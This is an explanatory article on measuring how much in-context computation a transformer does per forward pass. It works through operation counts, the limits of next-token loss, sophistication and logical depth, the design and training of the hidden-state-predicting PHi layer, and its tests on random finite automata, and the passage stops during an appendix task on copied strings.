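# Estimating how much computation a transformer does in one forward pass by predicting its hidden states

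## What "how much computation" can mean for one forward pass

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. For each token, it does a forward pass, which runs its input through a fixed series of arithmetic operations to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The model performs almost the same number of operations whether the next token is obvious or takes some working out, so counting them does not show when the model is working something out. Researchers have to estimate that from other evidence, chiefly the numbers the model holds internally during the pass and its final predictions.

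### Inside the pass

Tokens are pieces of text such as short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. Almost all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then revise that vector layer by layer. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, has about three billion parameters, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Its vectors are 3,072 numbers long and pass through 28 layers.

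Each layer has two steps. First, for each token's position, attention scores the earlier positions for relevance and mixes in information from them in proportion to the scores. Then a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The vector at one position after a given layer is that position's hidden state. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

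Training adjusts the parameters to lower the next-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is about 0.01 nats if the model gave that token a probability of 99 percent, and about 10.8 nats if it gave every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability.

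Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so later text cannot change the position's hidden states. The model can therefore process a whole prompt in a single pass, computing all positions in parallel at each layer. When it generates text, each new token needs its own pass, because the model has to pick a token before it can use that token as input. These passes take little computation, because the model stores and reuses the vectors that attention needs from earlier positions and runs only the newest position through the layers. Since a pass may cover a thousand positions or just one, comparisons of computation make sense only per position.

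### Four quantities under one name

"How much computation" could mean the number of operations executed. It could mean serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the previous one. It could mean the information the model has newly extracted from its input, such as a rule behind the text that it had not picked up a few tokens earlier. Or it could mean the computation without which the prediction would have been different.

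These come apart quite easily. Llama 3.2 3B needs about 6 trillion operations to read a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and about as many to write 1,000 tokens. But the reading goes through the 28 layers once, while the writing goes through them a thousand times in sequence. Operations are equal and serial depth differs by a factor of a thousand. (Within a single pass the depth never changes, which puts hard limits on what one pass can compute.)

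The amount of information a model extracts can also differ from how much that information changes its output. Early in a detective story, a model's hidden states may encode that the butler is left-handed. This barely changes its prediction for the next word, and the fact may not matter for another two hundred pages. A switch from English to French, by contrast, adds little information but changes nearly every probability in the output.

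Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multiple Token Divergence* that extracted information is also ambiguous. Information can increase at a step because the new token was unpredictable, or because the layers derived something that a simple module could not. An unexpected surname in a story, for example, adds a lot of information but requires no derivation. A measure of computation should exclude that information, so the paper's method also shows the newest token to the simple module.

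### Why the operation count hardly moves

The usual count goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who needed it to budget training runs. Nearly all of a transformer's arithmetic consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters. In such a product each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token. Attention adds some operations that involve no parameters, since it compares positions with one another. Together:

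operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × (number of layers) × (context length) × (vector width)

For a three-billion-parameter model, 2N is about 6 billion. With the dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B and a context of 1,000 tokens, the attention term adds 0.17 billion, or just under 3 percent. It would equal the parameter term at around 35,000 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues give the rule of thumb that attention stays a small share of the computation as long as the context is well below twelve times the vector width.

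The formula depends on the model's size and the text's length, but not on the text's content. It gives the same amount of computation for the last line of a licence as for the key step of a proof, if both are at the same position.

Later work has changed the details but kept this property. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a count for newer architectures that includes the output matrix and depends only on the model's shape, its vocabulary and the context length. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still starts from two operations per parameter per token. In the accounting of *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), everything in a transformer apart from attention takes the same amount of computation per token in training, prompt processing and generation. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many parallel feed-forward networks,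 but the number used is usually the same for every token, so the count is too.

### Why next-token loss is no substitute

The model's next-token loss measures how difficult a prediction is, which may vary even if the operations do not. The loss is readily available, but three kinds of input show why it fails as a measure of computation.

A model has low loss on the text of a popular software licence because it has seen the text often enough in training to recite it. Its loss is high on words in random order, and more computation would not lower it because the order has no pattern to find. A third example is a set of strings from a small, newly built random generator, whose rules the model has never seen and has to infer from the examples in its context. A model that infers these rules predicts the strings better.

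In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) trained small models from scratch on tasks of this sort. Next-token loss was lowest on memorised strings, highest on random ones and intermediate on the unfamiliar generators. Only the unfamiliar generators demanded real inference, but a text that alternated between trivial and random stretches would also have an intermediate loss. They also ran Llama 3.2 3B on licences, rote exercises such as multiplication tables, shuffled web text, novels it had presumably not seen and a private code base. Next-token loss again did not separate the inputs with new structure from those without.

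The licence and the random words do give a model a little to work out. It has to recognise which licence it is reading, and shuffled web text still has a topic and a vocabulary. The model can infer these from the first few dozen tokens, and there is little left to find out after that. Reciting the licence still takes billions of operations per token, as any text does. Calling this "no work" means counting only what the model builds from the input, not what it retrieves from its parameters. That seems a reasonable choice of definition.

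More generally, any given reduction in loss can be arbitrarily hard to achieve, a point Herrmann and colleagues take from the physicist Charles Bennett. Suppose a text contains a long run of decimal digits. Pure guessing gives a loss of 2.3 nats per digit. A model could bring this to zero by copying the digits from earlier in the prompt or, if they are digits from far into the expansion of pi, by calculating them. The reduction in loss is the same, but calculating the digits takes far more computation than copying them.

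### Code length, and the cost of a wrong code

Most of the measures that do better come from the theory of data compression. A good code uses few bits for likely symbols and many for unlikely ones, and the ideal length for a symbol of probability p is −log₂ p bits. The next-token loss is the same quantity in another unit, so the sum of the losses over a text is the length to which the model could compress it. The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in some code.

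Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the extra length one pays for using the wrong code. Say that a source emits four symbols with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. The ideal code gives them 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which makes 1.75 bits on average. Somebody who believes that all four are equally likely will spend 2 bits on each. The KL divergence from the true distribution to the believed one is the difference, 0.25 bits per symbol. For distributions P and Q the formula is

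D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence between P and Q is zero only when the two are equal, and swapping them generally changes the result. If Q is one predictor's distribution and P is the distribution of a better-informed predictor, the divergence measures the information gained in moving from Q to P. The PHi loss of Herrmann and colleagues applies this to hidden states, with the prediction from earlier states as Q.

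A description can also have two parts. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi gives the example of an astronomer's record of planetary positions. The first part states the laws of gravity and the parameter settings for the case, and the second lists the measurement errors that the laws don't explain. For the string 101010…, the first part is a small machine that repeats a pattern, and the second is the number of repetitions. The best split minimises the total length, because a crude model leaves a long list of errors and an overly elaborate one adds more to the first part than it removes from the second.

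### Sophistication and logical depth

Two definitions from the 1980s use such descriptions to measure how much is going on in a piece of data. Koppel's *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* defines sophistication as the size of the structured part of the shortest description. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) defines it as the length of the shortest program p that produces the string from some additional data d. The program p must give a result for any data, and p and d together may be at most c bits longer than the shortest possible program for the string. Sophistication is close to zero for coin flips, because d holds the whole sequence and p only has to print it. It is also close to zero for a string of zeros.

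Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, cannot make this distinction. Antunes and colleagues compare n random bits with a very long table that records which programs shorter than n bits halt. The shortest program for either is about n bits long, even though the table is highly structured and the random bits have no structure.

Bennett's logical depth is the time that a near-shortest program needs to produce the data. In a 2012 blog post, *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself*, he writes of the "number-crunching" needed to get from a concise description to the object. A random string is shallow because the program that simply prints it is fast and about as short as any. A string of zeros is shallow because a short loop produces it. Bennett notes in *Complexity in the Universe* that the second million digits of pi look random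 but come from a short program that runs for a long time. They may well be deep, though nobody has proved that no quick and equally short program exists. An old object can still be shallow, such as a billion-year-old rock whose ageing a computer can replay quickly.

Sophistication and depth are both low for recited text and for random text, unlike next-token loss. Sophistication is a description length, while depth is a running time. The digits of pi have low sophistication because a short program generates them, but their depth may be large. A measure based on description length would therefore probably miss the work a model does when it applies a simple rule over many steps.

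Antunes and colleagues prove that sophistication and depth agree up to logarithmic terms, once depth is converted from running time to program length. The conversion uses the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that a halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the equivalence doesn't help with actual hardware. They also show that sophistication is unstable, because for some strings a slight change in the tolerance c lowers it by three quarters of the string's length.

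### Why researchers fall back on learned estimates

Neither quantity is computable in general. Finding the shortest program for a string means testing the shorter candidates, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Vitányi lists the uncomputability of sophistication among his results. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) and *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) both note that logical depth is uncomputable. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) recall in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that nobody can prove within a given formal system that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas frontier models hold terabytes.

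Finzi and colleagues also object that sophistication puts no limit on how long a program may run, while real observers have limited compute. This problem would remain even if sophistication could be computed. The output of a good encryption routine has a very short description for anyone with the key and unlimited time. An observer with ordinary compute and no key can't tell it from noise, so a sensible measure should treat it as noise. A forward pass is also limited, to a few billion operations per token. Finzi and colleagues therefore define epiplexity, the length of the model part of the best two-part description among programs that finish within a set time. For neural networks, they estimate it from training, roughly as the area between the loss curve and its final level. However, epiplexity describes what a model can learn from a whole dataset and gives no number for a single pass.

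The work on forward passes likewise replaces the search over all programs with a small network that learns to predict hidden states, and uses the code length this network achieves. This length is an upper bound because a better predictor might have found a shorter code, so the score always depends partly on the predictor. Herrmann and colleagues present their measure as such a bound on the length of the program that a model builds from its input, and leave its exact relation to sophistication open.

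## Building a layer that predicts hidden states

Herrmann and colleagues presented such a network at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their PHi layer, short for "prediction of hidden states", sits in the middle of a language model. At every position, it turns the hidden state into a noisy code, predicts that code from the codes at earlier positions, and passes only the code on to the rest of the model. The PHi loss at each position is the amount of information in the code that the layer failed to predict.

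Compressing the hidden state removes much of the information that hardly affects later predictions. A more obvious design would train a network to predict the next hidden state directly and measure the distance between the predicted and actual states, but that distance would count the useless information as heavily as the useful information. It also isn't a code length, so it can't be related to the size of a program. KL divergence instead gives a result in nats, although these are harder to interpret than they seem.

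### Where the idea comes from

Schmidhuber (1992) argued in *Learning Complex, Extended Sequences Using the Principle of History Compression* that only unexpected inputs can matter to a network that reads a sequence. A record of the sequence can leave out every input the network predicted correctly, because anyone with the same network can reconstruct those inputs.

A companion paper by Schmidhuber, *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, describes a pair of networks built on this principle. The automatizer reads every input and predicts the next one. Only the inputs it fails to predict go to the chunker, which works on a much shorter sequence as a result. The automatizer is also trained to predict the chunker's internal state, and so learns the longer patterns the chunker has found. On a task with 20 steps between the relevant events, ordinary recurrent networks made no progress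 in over a million training sequences, while most runs of the paired networks needed fewer than 5,000.

A refined version measures the degree of surprise, using the same quantity as the next-token loss. A later retrospective, *Deep Learning* (2020), describes each level of such a hierarchy as minimising the description length of the level below.

Herrmann and colleagues point out that this training did not push the chunker's states to become predictable. A PHi layer trains the codes and their predictor together, and a code that is hard to predict increases the loss.

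The method for building this layer comes from *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), which introduced the variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder learns to compress data such as images. An encoder network turns an image into a code, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from that code. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) instead of a single value, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. Training penalises the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions and a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The fixed Gaussian is called the prior, and it describes the code before anyone has seen the image. The encoder's distribution is called the posterior, and it takes the image into account.

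A PHi layer keeps the encoder, the decoder and the penalty, but its prior is a network that predicts each code from the earlier ones. The decoder's output also doesn't have to resemble the original hidden state, as long as the model can still predict the next token from that output.

### The layer step by step

Take a transformer with 12 layers and insert the PHi layer after the sixth. The six bottom layers, B, process the tokens as usual and produce a hidden state at position t:

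h_t = B(x_1, …, x_t)

The encoder multiplies h_t by one matrix to get a mean, and by another to get a standard deviation, for every number in the latent code z_t. ("Latent" means that the code is internal to the model.) This gives the posterior:

q(z_t | h_t) = Gaussian with mean μ(h_t) and standard deviation σ(h_t)

Meanwhile the prior, a small transformer of its own, predicts the same code from the earlier ones:

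p(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1})

It has no access to h_t or to the current token x_t. Next, the layer draws a value for z_t from the posterior, and the decoder, which is one more matrix, turns it into a substitute hidden state:

h′_t = a(z_t)

The six top layers, T, take the substitutes h′_1, …, h′_t and produce the probabilities for token x_{t+1}. The PHi layer interrupts the residual stream itself, so nothing from the bottom layers reaches the top except through the codes. The PHi loss is the divergence between the two distributions for z_t:

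L_PHi(t) = D( q(· | h_t) ‖ p(· | z_1, …, z_{t−1}) )

For a whole text, Herrmann and colleagues take the average over all positions.

Suppose a prompt lists invented nouns with their plurals, and every plural ends in "-ul". At the first plural, the hidden state contains an ending that could not be predicted from the earlier codes, so the PHi loss should be high. By the tenth plural, the ending is predictable, and the loss there should be low. The top layers can use attention to look back at earlier codes, so the rule has to pass through the PHi layer only once. The loss at each position then measures how much the model's in-context program (the rule or structure it infers from its input) has grown. Unless the prior also receives the current token, the nouns add to the loss too, because the model needs each one to write its plural.

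### One dimension in numbers

For two Gaussians, the KL divergence has a simple formula. With posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prior mean m and standard deviation s, it is

D = ln(s/σ) + [σ² + (μ − m)²] / (2s²) − ½

If the posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then D = 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5, or about 0.82 nats. The distance between the means contributes 0.5 nats, and the posterior's smaller standard deviation contributes the other 0.32.

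Suppose instead that the earlier codes allowed a better prediction, giving a prior with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.6. The hidden state and its posterior are the same as before, but D falls to about 0.04 nats because nearly all of the hidden state's content could be predicted from the earlier codes.

The width of the posterior determines how precisely the code transmits a number. With the first prior, halving the standard deviation to 0.25 raises the loss from 0.82 to 1.42 nats, and each further halving adds nearly 0.69 nats, or one bit. Without noise the loss would be infinite, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. The noise also forces the encoder to trade off precision against loss for each number separately.

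### Training

The training objective adds the two losses at every position:

L(t) = L_NLL(t) + L_PHi(t)

L_NLL is the ordinary next-token loss, computed from the substitute hidden states. If training minimised only this term, the encoder could shrink the noise towards zero and pass everything on. The encoder could minimise the PHi loss alone by outputting the prior's prediction every time, but then the code would contain no information. With both terms, information should stay in the code only if it reduces the loss on later tokens by more than it increases the PHi loss.

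Training works by computing how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss, and a random draw seems to block this. There is no obvious answer to how much a die roll would have changed if the die had been slightly different. Kingma and Welling solve the problem by moving the randomness outside the network. The layer draws a number ε from a standard Gaussian, which doesn't depend on any parameter, and computes

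z = μ + σε

With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.4, z is 0.8. Raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 lowers z by 0.004. These slopes carry the training signal back through the encoder into the bottom layers. Kingma and Welling found the more direct way of estimating the slopes too noisy to be practical. With their own method, one draw per data point was enough when they trained in batches of 100.

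### The codes as a message

Herrmann and colleagues interpret the summed PHi loss as the length of a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the trained model, so the message doesn't need to include the model's parameters. The sender can then encode a text in a message whose length is the sum of the text's next-token losses. Similarly, the sender can use the prior to transmit the codes z_1, z_2, … in a message whose length is the sum of the PHi losses.

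The codes are real numbers, so the sender can't transmit them exactly. The KL divergence instead measures roughly how much information the sender must transmit for the receiver to get a random draw from the posterior. For instance, both sides could use a shared random number generator to draw the same list of candidates from the prior. The sender then picks a candidate that is approximately a draw from the posterior and transmits its position in the list, which takes about as many nats as the divergence, plus some overhead. At 0.82 nats the sender needs to look at roughly two or three candidates, and at 0.04 nats the first is usually good enough.

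Such a message is useful to a receiver who wants the token at position 200 and doesn't have the 199 tokens before it. The sender transmits the first 199 codes. The receiver decodes them and runs the top layers, which gives probabilities for token 200, and the sender encodes that token accordingly. The total length is

L_NLL(200) + L_PHi(1) + … + L_PHi(199)

This is a two-part description, like the astronomer's laws and measurement errors. The codes are the model part, and the next-token loss accounts for what they do not determine. Under this interpretation, the summed PHi loss is an upper bound on the length of the in-context program.

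However, the sender could transmit the 199 tokens instead, and the receiver could compute the codes by running the bottom layers. The codes therefore never need a longer message than the tokens. Yet Herrmann and colleagues report that the hidden states take many more bits to encode than the tokens, most likely because they have so many dimensions. The summed PHi loss may still be a valid upper bound, but the ordinary next-token loss gives a much lower one.

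The excess has to come from the prior. Menon, Blei and Vondrick (2022), in *Forget-me-not! Contrastive Critics for Mitigating Posterior Collapse*, recall that the average divergence in a variational autoencoder is the sum of the information that the codes carry about the input and the mismatch between the prior and the codes that actually occur. The same is true for a sequence of codes with a learned prior. Codes can't carry more information about a text than the text contains, and the next-token loss puts an upper limit on that amount, so any divergence above the limit is mismatch.

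The PHi loss can be much larger than the information a token supplies. Suppose the next token is A or B with equal probability, and one number in the code is close to −1 for A and close to +1 for B, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The token supplies one bit, or 0.69 nats. A Gaussian prior has only one peak, so the best one is wide and centred on 0, which gives a PHi loss of 2.31 nats. If ten numbers in the code all repeat the distinction, the loss is 23 nats, though the token still supplies only 0.69 nats.

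The measure is supposed to detect part of the mismatch. If the bottom layers take several steps to derive something that the small prior can't reproduce from earlier codes, the score should rise. But redundancy and the shape of the prior also raise it, and we can't tell from the total how much each contributes.

### Mean instead of sum

According to the appendix of Herrmann and colleagues, the models trained from scratch used the mean of the divergences over the numbers in a code during training, which helps explain why the messages are so long. The message length is the sum of these divergences. Their codes have 768 numbers, so the reported score is 1/768 of the message length.

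A PHi loss of 0.05 from such a model corresponds to 38 nats per token. The artificial texts in these experiments use at most 18 different symbols each, so even a completely random symbol takes no more than 2.9 nats to encode once the alphabet is known.

Taking the mean also changes what the model learns, because a nat of code then counts for only 1/768 of a nat of next-token loss in the training objective. Suppose a piece of information takes 3 nats to pass on and reduces the loss on the tokens that follow by 1 nat. To get the shortest total description, the encoder should drop it. With the mean, passing it on adds only 0.004 nats to the objective and reduces the loss by 1, so the encoder keeps it. The codes therefore fill up with information that the best two-part description would leave out, and multiplying the score by 768 afterwards doesn't remove it.

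The paper gives no reason for using the mean, but the sum would probably have worked badly. A code can save at most as many bits on the next token as it carries, and transmitting it takes at least that many bits. Information that helps predict only one later token would therefore save no more bits than it takes to transmit. Much of text prediction relies on short-lived information like this, such as the fact that the last word was "of". With the sum, only information that helps repeatedly would be worth transmitting. Such reusable information is close to the notion of a program, but a model limited to it would predict poorly.

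Minimising the true sum would also have kept the loss on the codes low. A layer that passes on pure noise has zero loss on its codes, and the top layers can still guess each token by its overall frequency, with a loss of a few nats. If training had minimised the true sum successfully, the loss on the codes could not exceed the loss from that guessing, since pure noise would then give a lower sum. So the finding that the loss is far higher on hidden states than on tokens fits the lighter weighting.

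For the Llama 3.2 3B experiments, the appendix doesn't specify a mean or a sum. The paper attributes the difference in scale between the small model's scores and Llama's to the size of their hidden states. That explanation would fit a sum for Llama better than a mean, but it isn't conclusive.

The PHi loss is therefore only a relative measure. It isn't a program length in nats, so a score of 0.10 doesn't mean that the model built a program twice as long as it did for a score of 0.05. Within one trained model, the number of dimensions, the loss weight and the prior are the same for every text, so a higher score on one text than on another may reflect a difference in what the model extracted. Herrmann and colleagues report the scores of their small models relative to the score on memorised sequences. But redundancy in the codes could also vary from one kind of text to another, so experiments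 on tasks of known difficulty are needed to check whether the ranking is right.

### Posterior collapse

If the codes carry almost no information, the layer has undergone posterior collapse. Menon and colleagues explain how this happens in variational autoencoders. A sufficiently flexible decoder can produce plausible data without using the code. Training then pushes the encoder's output toward the prior, because any deviation adds to the penalty. Neither network's output depends on its input, yet the training objective still looks good.

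The top layers of a model with a PHi layer depend more heavily on the codes because they get no other information about the text. Collapse should therefore noticeably raise the next-token loss. It can still happen, perhaps because the top layers can make little use of the codes early in training, when the penalty already pulls the codes towards the prior. Herrmann and colleagues found a very low PHi loss and a much higher next-token loss in Llama when the PHi layer came too early in the model, and they suspect collapse.

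Collapse is a particular problem for measuring computation, because a collapsed layer gives every text a low score, whether it is a proof or a recited licence. A low PHi loss is therefore meaningful only if the next-token loss has stayed close to that of the model without the layer.

To counter collapse, Menon and colleagues add a matching task to training. A critic receives a batch of inputs and a batch of codes and must match each code to its input. It can succeed only if the codes carry information about the inputs, so rewarding its success encourages informative codes. In one version, the self-critic, the encoder does the matching by checking which input's posterior gives a code the highest probability. This requires no additional parameters.

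One earlier remedy phases in the penalty gradually, on a schedule that takes several experiments to tune. Another updates the encoder many times, for instance 50, for each update of the decoder. Menon and colleagues used the critic to get competitive results in much less training time on two text datasets and one image dataset.

Herrmann and colleagues used the self-critic, with a weight of 0.1, for the models they trained from scratch. The critic rewards any information that helps identify the input, even if it is useless for predicting later tokens. This might raise the PHi loss on random text, where the loss should be low. The small weight limits this effect, and so does the task, because the reward stops growing once the critic matches every pair correctly.

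### The remaining choices

The published settings for the two kinds of transformer experiment are these:

| | Trained from scratch | Llama 3.2 3B, frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 12 | 28 |
| Width of hidden states | 768 | 3,072 |
| Numbers in each code | 768 | 3,072 |
| Position of the PHi layer | after layer 6 | after layer 2, 4, 6, … or 28 |
| Encoder and decoder | linear | linear |
| Prior | one transformer layer | one transformer layer |
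| Training steps | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Batch size | 16 | 2 |
| Weight of the self-critic | 0.1 | not used |

Herrmann and colleagues also inserted a PHi layer between the two layers of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time. The method works for any sequence model that can be split into a lower and an upper part.

Anyone building a PHi layer has to decide whether to train the rest of the model with it. In joint training, the bottom layers can learn to produce states that compress well, and the top layers can learn to tolerate noise. The score then comes closer to the intended quantity because the hidden states contain less useless information. But the score describes a model trained for the measurement, and training a large model from scratch is expensive.

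Freezing the model and training only the PHi layer takes little compute and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. But the model was never trained to make its hidden states compact or predictable, and its top layers never received noisy substitutes for those states during training. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as a practical weakness of the method in their later paper on Multiple Token Divergence. They write that the bottleneck can degrade the model's predictions, that the additional training can be unstable, and that the results are very sensitive to the layer's position and the loss weights. They would have liked to train large models from scratch, or at least fine-tune them, so that the models could adapt to the bottleneck.

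The builder also has to choose the size of the code. In all the published experiments, the code has as many numbers as the hidden state, so the compression comes entirely from the noise and the penalty. This way, the builder doesn't have to guess how much information the model needs, and the encoder can let unneeded numbers follow the prior, which adds almost nothing to the penalty. A smaller code would impose a hard limit and leave less room for redundancy, but it might lose information that a difficult text requires. Herrmann and colleagues suggest trying codes made of discrete symbols, which could put the PHi loss and the next-token loss on more comparable scales.

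The strength of the prior affects which codes count as new. A very weak prior would miss simple regularities, such as a code that repeats every three positions, so the score would rise for texts that require little computation. A very strong prior would predict everything that follows from the earlier codes, however much work it took to derive, so the score would reflect only unpredictable input and not the model's computation. A prior with one transformer layer, compared with the six bottom layers, is a compromise. It can look up and combine earlier codes, but it probably can't redo several steps of processing. The LSTM experiment also used a transformer layer as its prior.

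Finally, the loss weight controls how strongly training penalizes information in the codes. A high weight keeps only the most helpful information but risks worse predictions or collapse, while a low weight protects the predictions but lets in more irrelevant detail. In the models trained from scratch, both losses had a nominal weight of 1. Because the divergence was averaged over 768 dimensions, this amounts to a weight of 1/768 on the full divergence. Herrmann and colleagues kept the mean and the same width in their later paper, but placed the PHi layer after layer 10 instead of layer 6. They note that the loss weight determines whether a change in the in-context program registers as larger or smaller than the resulting change in the model's output.

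## Testing the measure on tasks of known difficulty

Testing whether the PHi loss ranks texts correctly requires texts whose correct ranking is already clear. Herrmann and colleagues started with strings from small random generators, because the length of a generator's rules can be calculated, and turned to real text afterwards. Ordinary prose is a poor choice for this check because nobody can say how much structure a page of a novel contains for a model to infer.

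### Generators whose size one can compute

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the task in *In-Context Language Learning*. A model reads several strings from an unfamiliar generator and has to predict further strings from the same one. The generator is a probabilistic finite automaton (PFA), which has a few states connected by arrows called edges, each labeled with a token. To produce a string, the PFA starts in a random state, follows one of its outgoing edges, chosen with equal probability, outputs that edge's token, and repeats from the new state.

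One example is an automaton with three states. From state 1, an edge marked *a* leads to state 2 and an edge marked *b* leads to state 3. From state 2, the only edge is *c*, which leads back to state 1. From state 3, *a* leads to state 1 and *d* leads to state 2. One possible string is *acbdcac*. Anyone who knows the automaton can predict that *c* follows *d*. After an *a*, the next token must be *c* if the *a* came from state 1, and either *a* or *b* if it came from state 3. The token before the *a* determines which state it came from.

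Herrmann and colleagues use automata with 3 to 12 states, 1 to 4 edges per state and 4 to 18 different tokens. Each sequence contains 10 to 20 strings of 10 to 50 tokens, all from one automaton. Every sequence uses a new automaton, so the model has to infer the rules from the strings instead of storing them in its parameters.

The description length of an automaton A with n states and m edges, using v tokens out of a total vocabulary of V, is

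C(A) = log₂ (V choose v) + m (2 log₂ n + log₂ v)

The first term is the number of bits needed to say which v tokens the automaton uses. Each edge then needs log₂ n bits for the state it leaves, log₂ n bits for the state it enters, and log₂ v bits for its token. With a total vocabulary of 18, the three-state example and two larger automata come out as follows:

| States | Edges | Tokens used | Bits to choose the tokens | Bits per edge | C(A) in bits |
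| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 11.6 | 5.2 | 37 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 15.4 | 7.6 | 92 |
| 12 | 36 | 16 | 7.3 | 11.2 | 409 |

The edges account for most of the description length in all but the smallest automata. The formula is somewhat wasteful because it encodes the order in which the edges are listed and the numbering of the states, neither of which affects the strings. A code that left these out would save about 170 of the 409 bits, but large automata would still need much longer descriptions than small ones.

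A model that has memorized ten automata only has to identify which one produced the strings. That takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, regardless of the automata's size. An average sequence has about 450 tokens, so a measure that counted exactly the bits of the in-context program would average 0.9 bits per token for the 12-state automaton, 0.2 for the 5-state one, and less than 0.01 for the choice among ten.

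But C(A) describes the generator, and a model can predict the strings quite well without reconstructing it. Akyürek and colleagues looked inside transformers trained on this task and found attention heads that search the earlier text for the last two tokens and attend to the token that came next. When the input ended in *nh*, such a head attended to whatever had followed *nh* before. It didn't single out tokens produced in the same state of the automaton, which one would expect it to do if the model had inferred the states.

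The predictions are consistent with this. Akyürek and colleagues compared probability distributions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. A large transformer's predictions were 0.36 away from the true automaton's, but only 0.21 away from those of a simple table that counts which token followed each pair of tokens. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that received only such counts. Some evidence goes against this, since probes detected whether the automaton was in the same state at two positions more accurately from the transformers' hidden states than from those of other networks.

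A table of counts tends to grow with the automaton, because more edges produce more distinct pairs of tokens. A measure that increased with the table's size would therefore also correlate with C(A), so we can't tell from these experiments whether the in-context program is an automaton or a table.

### Four tasks, one of which needs inference

Herrmann and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer and a two-layer LSTM from scratch, each with a PHi layer in the middle. Every training sequence came from one of four tasks, chosen with equal probability:

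- memorised sequences, made by stringing together ten fixed random strings in random order
- memorised automata, with strings from one of ten fixed PFAs
- new automata, with strings from a PFA that the model had never seen
- random tokens

In 10 training runs, both networks had a high PHi loss only on the new automata. The loss on memorised automata and random tokens stayed close to the loss on memorised sequences, which is the zero point in the paper's comparison.

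The comparison between memorised and new automata is the most informative, because the strings look alike. In both tasks, each token reveals a random choice between a state's edges, which carries a little over one bit on average, and the model needs that information to predict the next token. The choice is equally unpredictable in both tasks, so it can't explain the gap in PHi loss. The most likely reason for the gap is that the model has to infer the new automata but can retrieve the memorised ones.

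The random-token task tests whether the measure only tracks novelty. It contains more information per token than any other task, so a measure of raw novelty would give it the highest score. The training objective penalises codes that carry information that isn't useful later, and the low score on random tokens indicates that the encoder learned to leave them out.

The LSTM result is harder to interpret. Akyürek and colleagues tested ten kinds of network on new automata, and most of the non-transformers, including LSTMs, did worse than a plain table of counts unless they had a lot of training data. Herrmann and colleagues trained their networks on about 120,000 sequences from new automata, three times the largest training set in the earlier work, so their LSTM may have learned the task reasonably well. But its high PHi loss only shows that its codes were hard to predict, and is not evidence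 that it inferred the automata correctly.

### Larger and smaller automata

Herrmann and colleagues also tested whether the PHi loss rises with the size of the automaton, which is a finer test than separating one demanding task from three easy ones. They trained another transformer on new automata only, so that memorised ones could not bias the result, and tested it on 1,000 sequences, each from a different unfamiliar automaton.

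Larger automata also tend to produce less predictable strings, so a measure could correlate with C(A) merely because it rises with next-token loss. It would then add no information beyond that loss. The paper uses two methods to rule this out. The first groups tokens with similar next-token loss into bins and compares the PHi loss within each bin. In every bin, tokens from more complex automata had a higher PHi loss.

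The other method, partial correlation, uses one straight line to predict a sequence's PHi loss from its mean next-token loss and another to predict C(A) from the same loss. The partial correlation is the correlation between the errors of these two predictions. It was r = 0.37, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.43.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one quantity explains in another. Here, PHi loss explains 14 percent of the variance in complexity that next-token loss leaves unexplained, or between 10 and 18 percent across the interval. If both quantities follow bell curves and two automata have strings with the same next-token loss, guessing that the one with the higher PHi loss is more complex would be right about 62 percent of the time.

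A result of 62 percent is modest for a task built to suit the measure. Averaging over tokens may explain part of the shortfall. An automaton has a fixed description length, but 200 bits average 0.67 bits per token over 300 tokens and 0.33 over 600. Even a perfect measure of the total would correlate imperfectly with C(A) once divided by sequence length. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the mean suits sequences of equal length, and suggest sums or averages over the highest-scoring tokens as alternatives.

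### Why copying raises the score

In an appendix, Herrmann and colleagues add a fifth task, on which the measure goes wrong. The model reads new random strings, each of which appears twice in the same sequence. On the second appearance, the model can predict nearly every token by looking up the first. The transformer's PHi loss is clearly raised even though there is no rule to infer. It is still well below the loss on new automata.

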